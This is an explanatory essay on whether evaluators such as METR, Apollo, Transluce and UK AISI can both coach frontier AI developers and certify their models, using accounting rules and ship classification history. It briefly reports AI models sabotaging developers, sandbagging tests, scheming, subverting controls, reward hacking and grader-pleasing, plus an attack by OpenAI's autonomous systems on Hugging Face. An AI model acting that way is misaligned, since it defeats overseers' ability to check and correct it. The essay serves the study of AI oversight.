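# Can one institution both coach AI developers and certify their models safe?

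## What is the difference between coaching and certifying, and why might they conflict?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, let a few outside organisations, called evaluators, examine those models for dangers such as the ability to help with weapons or hacking. Some evaluators also advise developers on how to fix the problems they find. If governments, insurers and customers want a formal statement that a model is safe enough, these evaluators are the obvious candidates to give it. But an evaluator that has advised a developer might not be able to judge that developer's model impartially.

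Suppose an evaluator finds a way around the filter that should stop a chatbot from helping someone make a biological weapon. Its staff spend some weeks with the developer's engineers and suggest a second filter, which the engineers build. Three months after the evaluator found the flaw, a regulator asks it whether the safeguard is adequate. The evaluator knows the safeguard as well as anyone outside the company, but it would be judging something that was half its own idea.

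Something similar happened in 2025, without the regulator. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May. OpenAI strengthened them, the institute attacked again, and the two teams met about once a week through the summer. The institute's work produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and it judged at the end that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives such work two purposes, to help governments understand AI's risks and to help developers secure their systems. The institute did not certify the safeguards. It compared them with their earlier versions, but the regulator in June wants to know whether the safeguards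 are good enough, and a safeguard can improve a great deal without meeting that standard.

### What each owes, and to whom

Coaching is paid or unpaid advice to a developer on how to improve a model, a safeguard or a safety policy. Certification is a formal statement by a body other than the maker that a product meets a stated standard, and outsiders rely on that statement.

The coach serves the developer, who can ignore its advice. The certifier serves people who cannot look inside the product, including the hospital that buys it, the insurer that covers the hospital, the regulator, and people who never chose to use it. Above all, the certifier owes them a willingness to refuse certification. A coach has done well if its client passes, but when all of a certifier's clients pass, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has done well or stopped looking for problems.

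ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard, provides the common vocabulary for testing and certification. It defines certification as attestation by a third party, and attestation as issuing a statement that something fulfils specified requirements. The first party is the maker, whose own attestation is only a "declaration". A second party, such as a buyer, has a user's interest in the product. A third party is independent of the maker and has no such interest. According to a note to these definitions, an outside body that acts on the maker's behalf and under the maker's control still counts as a first party, like a consultant who carries out a company's internal audits. An evaluator that works to the developer's instructions in March is therefore a first party for that work. The definitions leave open whether it can act as a third party in June.

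Testing, review and auditing lie between advising and certifying. Testing measures some characteristic by a set procedure. For example, a test might find that eleven of a thousand attempts to get round a filter succeed. Review assesses whether the evidence is good, for instance whether those thousand attempts resemble what a determined attacker would try. An audit gathers evidence and compares it with requirements set beforehand. The certifier makes a decision and signs a statement only after these steps. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for audits of frontier developers to cover the whole company, including its security and decision-making, with deep access to confidential information. The paper also acknowledges that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for such audits exist yet. Without a standard, a certifier can only give an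 opinion, so this is an obstacle to certification even where there is no conflict of interest.

A test report can help a developer a great deal without being coaching. European Accreditation is the association of the bodies that vet Europe's certifiers. Its *Question 41.1 Impartiality, Cl. 5.2.5 of ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* (2021) quotes a rule for those who certify management systems, the procedures by which an organisation runs itself. Neither the certifier nor any other part of the same legal entity may offer consultancy, which includes "giving specific advice, instructions or solutions". By that test, an evaluator could report that a certain kind of attack gets through, but could not propose adding a second filter to stop it. This distinction is probably harder to maintain for an AI safeguard than for a quality manual, because an exact account of an attack often reveals most of the fix, and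 an evaluator that retests every week influences the design even if nobody writes down a recommendation.

### Three threats to the certifier's judgement

Accountants have long considered what can go wrong when one firm both advises and judges. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025) lists five kinds of "threat" to a professional's conduct, three of which matter most for evaluators. A threat here is a risk, not a finding that anyone has judged badly. The professional must assess it and then remove it, reduce it to an acceptable level, or decline the work.

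The self-review threat is the risk that a judge will overlook or excuse faults in something they helped make. The evaluator's staff designed the second filter against the attacks they knew about in March. When they test it in June, they think of those attacks first, and the filter stops them. A stranger with different habits might have broken it in an afternoon. IESBA lists anchoring (judging later information against whatever came first) and confirmation bias among the tendencies that can distort professional judgement, and neither requires bad faith. Its definition of self-review also covers earlier work by someone else in the same firm, so sending a different team in June does not by itself remove the threat.

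The self-interest threat is the risk that a judge will be lenient to keep a client's money, access or goodwill. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many assessors as relatively small, and so vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies whose products they assess. An evaluator that refuses all fees can also have a reason to be lenient. For example, a non-profit's research might depend on seeing each new model some weeks before the public does. If it found a serious fault days before a launch, it would have to choose between writing that the safeguard fails and writing that further work would be welcome. As Brundage and colleagues note, developers take part in evaluations voluntarily, so an evaluator that wants to see the next model has a reason to avoid findings that would damage the relationship. This threat can arise without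 any coaching, but coaching increases it by giving the evaluator more to lose.

Long or close contact brings the familiarity threat, the risk that an evaluator will come to trust a developer too easily. For example, the staff of an embedded evaluator, who work inside the developer with access to its internal systems and employees, might share an office with the safety team for a year. When an engineer they have come to like says she has closed a gap in the monitoring logs, they might accept her word without rerunning the check.

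IESBA also distinguishes independence of mind from independence in appearance. Even if the June verdict is entirely honest, an insurer who learns what happened in March has reason to discount it, because the insurer can see the conflict but can't tell whether it affected the verdict. A certificate is useful only so far as outsiders rely on it, so the double role can make it less useful even when nobody was biased.

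### Why anyone would want one body to do both

The argument against separating coaches from certifiers rests on tacit knowledge, which people gain by working with a system and find hard to put in a document. By June the evaluator's staff know which part of the filter the engineers finished in a hurry, which logs are incomplete, and what sort of long, wandering conversation makes the model stop following its instructions. A newcomer might learn little of this from the full documentation.

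Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes such a relationship from the developer's side, with UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic found single evaluations valuable, but it says sustained collaboration let outside teams develop deep expertise in a system and find more complex faults. After the government testers found one flaw, Anthropic restructured the safeguard instead of patching that flaw. OpenAI also reports that UK AISI, with its inside view, found failures that would have been much harder for an ordinary attacker to find.

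Developers have their own reasons to praise a friendly arrangement, and neither account separates access from advice. The testers had access to prototype safeguards, models without protections, internal policy documents, and the scores that Anthropic's filters assigned. A certifier could have the same access for a year without ever recommending a repair. Much of the case for combining the jobs therefore depends on whether testers learn something from giving advice that they would not learn from access alone.

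### Payment, selection, access and advice

Arguments about an evaluator's independence often combine four separate questions: who pays the certifier, who chooses it, who has access to the inside of the company, and who advises the company. An evaluator can be independent in some of these respects and not in others. UK AISI is a publicly funded government body, but it works with developers by voluntary agreement, has deep access and helps them improve their safeguards. Financial auditors charge the companies they audit, but professional rules restrict what else they may sell to those companies. A professor who attacks a public chatbot on a research grant takes no fee from the developer, doesn't need to be appointed and gives no advice, but also has no inside access and may miss problems that aren't visible from outside.

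Payment and selection mostly increase the self-interest threat, prolonged access increases the familiarity threat, and advice increases the self-review threat. A remedy for one threat may not reduce the others. Brundage and colleagues discuss having insurers, regulators or an industry levy pay for audits. Any of these would reduce the developer's control over the evaluator's budget, but none would help the evaluator notice a flaw in a filter it had designed. A ban on advice would not stop a developer from shopping around for the most lenient certifier. Neither would a fee that stays the same whatever the verdict, because the certifier may still hope for next year's contract.

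Calling an assessor a "third party" does not settle the four questions either. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), at Carnegie Mellon University, propose third-party assurance for AI to prevent conflicts of interest. An outside assessor does remove the most obvious conflict, a developer assessing its own work, but can still take the developer's money and advise it. Brundage and colleagues go further, calling for strict boundaries between assurance and consulting and limits on how much an audit firm depends on any one client. In other fields, the usual benchmark is 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees from a single client. Brundage and colleagues doubt that evaluators could easily stay under it with so few frontier developers to work for, and they allow that the small pool of experts may call for different safeguards.

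### Why ships, and where the comparison fails

Shipping has combined these two roles for about two centuries. A classification society is a private body that writes technical rules for ships, inspects ships against them in what are called surveys, and issues certificates of class. *Classification societies*, an information paper from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), the trade body of the leading societies, traces the practice to marine insurers in eighteenth-century London who wanted an independent view of the ships they insured. Under the law of the sea, the country that registers a ship, its flag state, must ensure the ship's safety. Many flag states lack the staff or expertise, so they authorise societies, known as recognised organisations, to inspect and certify ships on their behalf. The country whose port a foreign ship visits may also inspect and detain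 the ship, a further check called port state control.

No other precedent is both as old and as close to what AI evaluators might become as the ship classification society. A society reviews a ship's design, sends surveyors to the yard during construction, certifies the result and returns to inspect the ship for as long as it stays in class. Governments rely on societies for expertise they lack themselves. Shipowners, builders and insurers instruct and pay the societies, but Smeele and Stevens point out in *Classification societies and the public interest* that the societies have to develop standards that protect everyone affected by shipping. They see a parallel with accountants and credit rating agencies. IACS defines a classification society as one that owners and builders do not control and that has no interests in their businesses, but the definition does not mention fees or advice.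 Port inspectors who had no part in issuing the certificates later inspect the ships, which helps show whether the certificates were sound. The Paris MoU, a regional agreement on port state control, rates the recognised organisations on their performance.

The comparison is weakest on the thing being inspected. A hull is a mature technology that wears in measurable ways. Surveyors can measure how much the steel has thinned, and they know from long experience which parts of an ageing ship to check. A surveyor may go aboard only once in twelve months and examine only a sample of the structure, which is tolerable because steel changes slowly. An AI system can give different answers to the same question, and Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* warns that one that passed last month may behave differently today. Brundage and colleagues think an audit's conclusions may become misleading in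 some respects within days or weeks, and they find no consensus yet on how large a change should trigger a new certification. They also warn of models that deliberately underperform in tests. And unlike the sea, people who want to misuse a model study it for weaknesses.

These differences don't clearly favor either combining the two roles or separating them. An AI certifier works without a settled rulebook on a product that may change by the week, so it probably has more to learn from working alongside the builders than a ship surveyor has, which strengthens the case for one body. But an evaluator of frontier models has only a handful of possible clients, so losing one would hurt it more. Its evidence is also less definite than a surveyor's measurement of a plate's thickness. In June the evaluator has to argue from a sample of attacks, some of which its own staff thought of in March, and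 it could easily give the filter the benefit of the doubt.

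## Who coaches AI developers and who judges their models today?

No outside body yet certifies a frontier model as safe in the strict sense of signing a statement that the model meets a set standard. Developers decide whether a model is ready for release, and outside evaluators supply evidence and opinions. OpenAI, for example, has let independent teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but it treats their results as a supplement to the tests its own safety framework requires.

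The closest thing to a certificate is probably a review by METR, a non-profit that spun out of the Alignment Research Center in 2023 and tests what AI systems can do on their own. In October 2025 it reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed whether its own models might sabotage, or deliberately undermine, the people they work for. METR (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. METR was giving its opinion of Anthropic's argument, with no agreed standard to judge it against, although an insurer might read the review as a pass. METR also thought that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of harmful reasoning that Anthropic's tests would miss. It considered this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited, an argument that would be less reassuring for a stronger model.

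The review also included METR's recommendations about tracking incidents, running more tests and filtering training data, so the same document contained both a verdict for outsiders and coaching for the developer.

METR now reviews Anthropic's risk reports regularly. Its *Updates*, a running list of its publications, includes five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. METR has also assessed several developers at once, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to their raw chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. METR then wrote a private report for each company, which the company could use to improve, and a public report, which could include only the confidential facts that the companies had approved.

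### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic moved first, announcing "employee-like access" for a METR team on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require narrow redactions.

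Anthropic's reason for the arrangement is that it can't publish everything behind its safety decisions, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, it shows the material to evaluators, who report their reasoned conclusions to the public. This is very close to a certifier's job, since people rely on METR to judge material they cannot see themselves.

METR's largest published piece of work at Anthropic shows how much reliance that can involve. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks,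 computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models, and METR used most of them to analyse data.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. It was quite uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

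Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

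That may well be a good reason, but METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers who can't see the evidence can't tell whether another competent team would have interpreted it the same way. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 to ask about the redactions. In reply, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

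Redaction has sometimes been lighter. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on a version of the report with five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each place where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence, so that readers could see where they had to take METR's word.

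Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Both have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, told reporters that an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests would help with the problem the Commons committee met, because a second evaluator could run them to check the first one's results.

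### Four evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access after details emerged of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, each with its own task and terms: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Apollo Research studies whether AI models scheme, meaning that they covertly work against what their developers intend. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether training rewards a model for subverting controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether a model's written reasoning would reveal it. For the first stage, OpenAI is to provide selected released and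 unreleased models, snapshots from partway through training, relevant training data, monitoring records, and researchers who can explain them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms at length.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. A stricter rule covers conversations. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo cannot publish that unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but also gives it control over some of the most useful information an embedded evaluator is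 likely to hear.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has the narrower task of assessing how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which is when a model games its grading instead of doing the work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December 2026, with access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's staff can read raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts from earlier runs and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

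Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve the individual staff members and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such a check is hard to avoid when evaluators will handle trade secrets, but a developer under assessment could also use it to keep out a hostile evaluator.

Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access or redactions. The committee may therefore learn of a serious fault in an internal-only model without the public learning of it. That would still be useful, but Transluce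 would then be advising the developer's overseers rather than informing the public.

METR intends to carry out two assessments at OpenAI. The first is on alignment, or whether a model does what its developers intend. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can sample the model at several stages, read records of what it did and design its own experiments. It sets its own priorities within the run and the access that OpenAI has agreed to. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed to a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models for misbehaviour.

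Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will embed researchers at OpenAI and use its own software to analyse OpenAI's models. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. In other professions, a cooling-off period makes people wait before moving between a company and its examiner.

Critics think this falls well short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees at all. Apollo's team can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal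 Slack messages. Von Arx argues that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, which a list of approved contacts could easily prevent.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to talk to people who are not on the list. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but sees the programme as a retreat from the September pledge. A pilot might reasonably begin with less access, but whether the pledge is kept will depend on whether that access grows. Transluce and OpenAI already plan a broader assessment for early 2027.

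### Where advice and judgement already meet

All four organisations at OpenAI are called embedded assessors, but Goodfire's work is mostly coaching. It mainly aims to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make their models safer, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

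There is nothing wrong with OpenAI getting such help, but it would be a problem if a regulator or customer took Goodfire's involvement as evidence that an independent body had judged the model. If someone later asked Goodfire whether a training run had gone well, it would be assessing a run it had helped debug.

METR is harder to classify because it both advises developers and judges their work. Its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports contain verdicts and recommendations, and its review of the February 2026 report led to changes that METR then reviewed. In October 2025, METR published a summary of its advice on OpenAI's experiments assessing the dangers of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, along with OpenAI's follow-up. METR has also offered developers feedback on their draft safety policies.

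METR also helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, in which a developer commits to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. In September 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals, it set out the basic components of such a policy and called the policies promising. An organisation that helped define what a good policy contains may be slow to notice a gap in the whole approach, even if it reads each company's version strictly.

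METR's monitoring work comes closest to the regulator's problem in June. According to METR's list of updates, one of its employees spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported on a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which one of its employees and someone from Redwood Research, another safety group, also found new weaknesses. If OpenAI fixes them and the provisional second assessment goes ahead, METR will be testing fixes for weaknesses it reported.

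This is a milder self-review threat than designing a filter and then approving it, because someone who has found a hole has good reason to check whether the company closed it properly. METR's staff might still return to the places where they broke in last time and miss a weakness elsewhere. Working with a second organisation should help, provided its people don't simply follow METR's earlier list.

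Apollo Research has also worked with OpenAI, jointly stress-testing training methods that OpenAI designed to prevent scheming. Apollo is now to assess whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert their controls. If OpenAI used those methods on the models being assessed, Apollo will partly be judging methods it helped to study and perhaps refine. But Apollo still published awkward results from the earlier collaboration, reporting that models increasingly favoured satisfying a grader over following users' instructions as reinforcement learning progressed.

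Publication rules can also turn a judge into a coach. In September 2026 OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, one of which gives it time to fix problems before the findings become public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is ordinary good practice for security holes, since early publication would help attackers. But it means the developer first receives the finding as private advice. Unless the evaluator describes the model as it was before the repair, readers of the later report may not learn how bad the problem was.

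Outsiders can see the advice METR gives in its published reviews. An insurer who reads that METR recommended more tests can ask, a year later, whether METR is now praising a programme that it suggested. Outsiders can't ask this about advice given in a private report or a weekly call, so it matters whether an evaluator makes its recommendations public.

### Firms with something else to sell

The non-profits avoid cash from developers. Commercial firms have more complicated ties to them, and Accenture has the most complicated ones. Anthropic lists Accenture among its independent evaluators, but the two companies were already business partners. In December 2025, they announced a joint business group with a practice dedicated to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on it. Accenture also sells services that help companies adopt Claude, and it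 launched a cybersecurity platform, Cyber.AI, with Anthropic.

The partnership matters to Accenture's plans for growth. In March 2026 the firm expected its work with newer AI and data partners such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir to more than double over the year, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Sees Work With Biggest AI Partners More Than Doubling* (2026). Accenture's revenue for one quarter was $18 billion, according to the same article.

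Anthropic states that an independent evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. A firm of Accenture's size could survive losing Anthropic as a client, so it may well pass a test of financial independence. It would have more trouble meeting the ISO/IEC definition of a third party, which requires having no user interest in the product. Accenture recommends Claude to its own clients, and a finding that Claude is unsafe would hurt that business. Limiting fees from a single client would not address this conflict, because the money also comes from firms that buy Accenture's help with Claude.

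Accenture could put its evaluators in a separate unit whose pay doesn't depend on Claude sales, but the head of the firm would still have an interest in both units. An outsider who knew about the partnership would want to see how the separation worked before relying on a favourable verdict.

Two other organisations combine advice and assessment more openly. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, sells consulting under published safeguards. UL, the American firm best known for testing electrical goods, offers advice and assessment together for AI products. UL has a long history of product testing, whereas most of the evaluators inside frontier developers began as research groups and are still working out their rules.

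Goodfire has commercial ties to two rival developers. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, a year and a half before Goodfire became an assessor at OpenAI. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. According to Mowshowitz, Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. Still, these ties give it unusual reasons to please both developers.

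### Governments as testers and advisers

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, also both coach developers and judge their models. The UK institute did both at its weekly meetings with OpenAI in 2025. Neither body depends on fees or needs to sell models or consulting. Their main difficulty is self-review, though they also need to keep developers willing to cooperate.

Publicly funded bodies are a useful comparison because they don't depend on developers' fees. If the British institute became lenient towards a safeguard it had helped to improve, fees could not be the reason. But it could still be reluctant to lose access to developers' models, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of giving advice.

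Public funding doesn't guarantee that the rest of the state sees the evidence either. In the letter refusing to give the Commons committee METR's full report, White praised Anthropic's work with the institute on the safety and security of its models and hoped it would continue. A company can cooperate closely with one part of a government and withhold documents from another, as long as cooperation with both is voluntary.

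### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and named METR as an example. A month before METR's employee-like access began, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that it is not, because METR is not independent, has too few people and has no power that Anthropic can't take away.

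Gyges starts with the familiarity threat posed by personal relationships. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some staff of AI labs. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to stand aside, and that METR's staff might have to do so under the same rules. Readers can take the disclosed ties into account, but they can't tell from the disclosure how much those ties affect any particular verdict.

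The essay's simpler claim about money is that free tokens are a form of payment, since tokens are the main thing AI companies sell. Gyges doesn't suggest that METR would resell them. But an evaluator that needs a lot of computing for its research would have to find other funding for it if the free tokens stopped, so they do create some dependence.

The other claim concerns donors. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of non-profit work on AI, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, it funded the centre from which METR spun out. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR has mostly cut its tie to Coefficient Giving, but Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that Coefficient Giving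 had funded. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof. METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over the six months to August 2026. If that total includes the RAND money, the RAND share is about a seventh, which is significant but hardly enough to control an organisation.

These links would not necessarily breach Anthropic's criteria, which concern whether an evaluator owns shares in the company or depends on it. This money comes from investors, through a foundation and a research institute. Whether that is enough distance is a matter of judgement. The donors might want Anthropic to do well, but some presumably also fund evaluators because they worry about what companies like Anthropic are building.

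The objection about staffing has held up well. METR had told the press that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic employs thousands. The assessment that followed took two and a half people eleven weeks, little more than six months of one person's work, and covered a single question. A team of this size can investigate a claim carefully, but it can't monitor a whole company the way Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors suggests.

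Gyges is also right that Anthropic entered the arrangement voluntarily and can end it, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. METR can embarrass Anthropic by publishing a complaint about how the company treated it, but it has no legal power to make the company produce a document or delay a release.

METR's conduct since then offers some evidence on the other side. In its November report, METR disclosed the redactions at the top of the page and said that most of the key evidence was missing. NPR reported that METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving also alarmed people in the field, some of whom called for new regulation. An evaluator that only wanted to please its host would probably have said less about both. But Anthropic broadly agreed with the conclusions, and its chief executive was already calling for the industry to slow down, so METR did not have to defy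 the company to publish them. A finding that Anthropic strongly disputed, shortly before an important release, would be a much better test of METR's independence.

The same assessment has since drawn a more specific complaint. Bak-Coleman (2026), citing the disclosures in METR's own report, writes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that one of the people who worked on the assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR still answered "No" in the report to the question of whether any evaluator also worked for the company. The question came from AEF-1, a checklist that the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, wrote as a minimum standard for independent work. The answer was correct because AEF-1 covers simultaneous employment but not a pending job offer, a consulting contract that has just finished or a job that someone left last month.

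Bak-Coleman gives other examples. A researcher who left OpenAI for METR was later credited in METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and the move doesn't appear in that report's checklist. Someone who consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating an OpenAI model. Medicine and science have stricter norms. The journal PNAS, for instance, treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred within 48 months before submission.

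AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. American heart specialists who write treatment guidelines must count a tie to the maker of a competing drug as relevant, and they can't vote on recommendations the tie affects. Goodfire's case shows why the gap in AEF-1 could matter, although Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it.

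These examples show that an evaluator can complete the checklist honestly and still leave out things an insurer would want to know, though none shows that anyone distorted a finding. Most of the gaps would be easy to close by asking about the past few years and about current job talks. The harder problem is that few people have the skill to evaluate frontier models, and many of them have worked for a frontier developer or might like to.

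Almost nothing in this dispute concerns advice. If METR stopped making recommendations, its staff would still have friends at Anthropic, and Anthropic would still provide some of its computing and could still end its access. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public. That could settle some of the questions about friendships and donors, but METR would still need Anthropic's permission to come back.

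## How did ship classification societies come to do both jobs?

The first ship register was run by insurers who did business at Edward Lloyd's coffee house in London, and they did not advise shipbuilders or charge them. These insurers, called underwriters, accepted the risk of a voyage in return for a premium. To price a voyage, an underwriter had to inspect the ship himself or trust second-hand reports. In 1760 a group of underwriters formed a society to inspect ships for them, and from 1764 it published a book grading ships' hulls and equipment. Subscriptions to the book paid for the surveyors, according to Lloyd's Register, the society's modern successor.

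Nearly all of the eleven members of the Lloyd's Register committee were underwriters, and subscribers who showed the register to an outsider faced a penalty, according to the University of Oxford's *The “A1” Reputation of the Lloyd’s Register of Shipping*. One of the register's purposes was to catch builders and owners who lied about a ship's age or repairs.

Insurers paid for the ratings they relied on, which is one of the arrangements Brundage and colleagues discuss for AI audits. This didn't make the ratings fair. In 1797 the society decided that a ship built in London could stay in the first class for thirteen years, but an identical ship from another British port for only eight. More than 40 per cent of that year's new ships came from those other ports. Angry shipowners helped found a rival society, which published its own register from 1799.

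The two registers listed mostly the same ships, and competition between them nearly ruined both. The underwriters' register lost an average of £500 a year for two decades. By 1833 it had 163 subscribers and the shipowners' register had 75.

The rival registers merged in 1834 as Lloyd's Register of British and Foreign Shipping. The new committee had eight merchants, eight underwriters and eight shipowners, and its first register attracted 721 subscribers, about three times the old registers' combined total. The merger ended the rivalry but gave shipowners a third of the seats on the body that judged their ships.

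### From grading ships to saying how to build them

The merged society published its first rules for surveying and classing ships in 1835, according to IMarEST (2024), a professional body for marine engineers. The rules for wooden ships eventually ran to eighty-one sections and even covered how to age and salt the timber. According to the University of Oxford case study, a competent carpenter could have built a seaworthy ship from them. Owners who wanted a new ship classed had to follow the rules. If they also let a surveyor supervise the work, they got fewer inspections later and lower premiums. The society marked other new ships "experimental", a word that alarmed insurers. It issued 271 certificates in 1837 and 1,206 in 1842.

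In 1853 Lloyd's Register began marking with a cross the ships its surveyors had supervised throughout construction. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *19th century Register Books* traces the mark to the colonies, particularly Canada, where the society wanted yards to benefit from British experience. So the surveyor in a Canadian yard was there partly to teach, and he also inspected the result. This is about the earliest clear case of one person doing both jobs.

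Surveyors learned from builders too. The first iron ships entered the register in the late 1830s, but Lloyd's Register had no full rules for iron until 1863. Until then it watched what the yards tried and put the methods that worked best into the rules. Liverpool's underwriters thought this too slow and started their own register of iron ships in 1862. Lloyd's Register moved faster on diesel engines. It published rules for them in 1914, when only 47 diesel ships existed, after its surveyors had consulted engineers and Rudolf Diesel. Evaluators of frontier models are arguably in the same position as surveyors of iron ships in 1840, because they also lack settled rules.

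### The trouble with local surveyors

Surveyors get to know shipbuilders by spending months in their yards, and many early surveyors knew them already. Jones (2023), in *Local knowledge, global change*, found that most of the surveyors Lloyd's Register hired from 1834 spent their whole surveying careers in one port, often the one where they already lived. John Brunton, appointed at Sunderland, was a local shipbuilder who had almost gone bankrupt the year before. The surveyor at Newport in 1844 had been foreman of a shipyard, still lived near it and had his own business. Surveyors were not supposed to own shares in ships, but one at Plymouth left some to his wife in his will. In 1851 the Newcastle surveyor, Matthew Poppelwell, led a public meeting of shipowners and spoke for them on trade policy.

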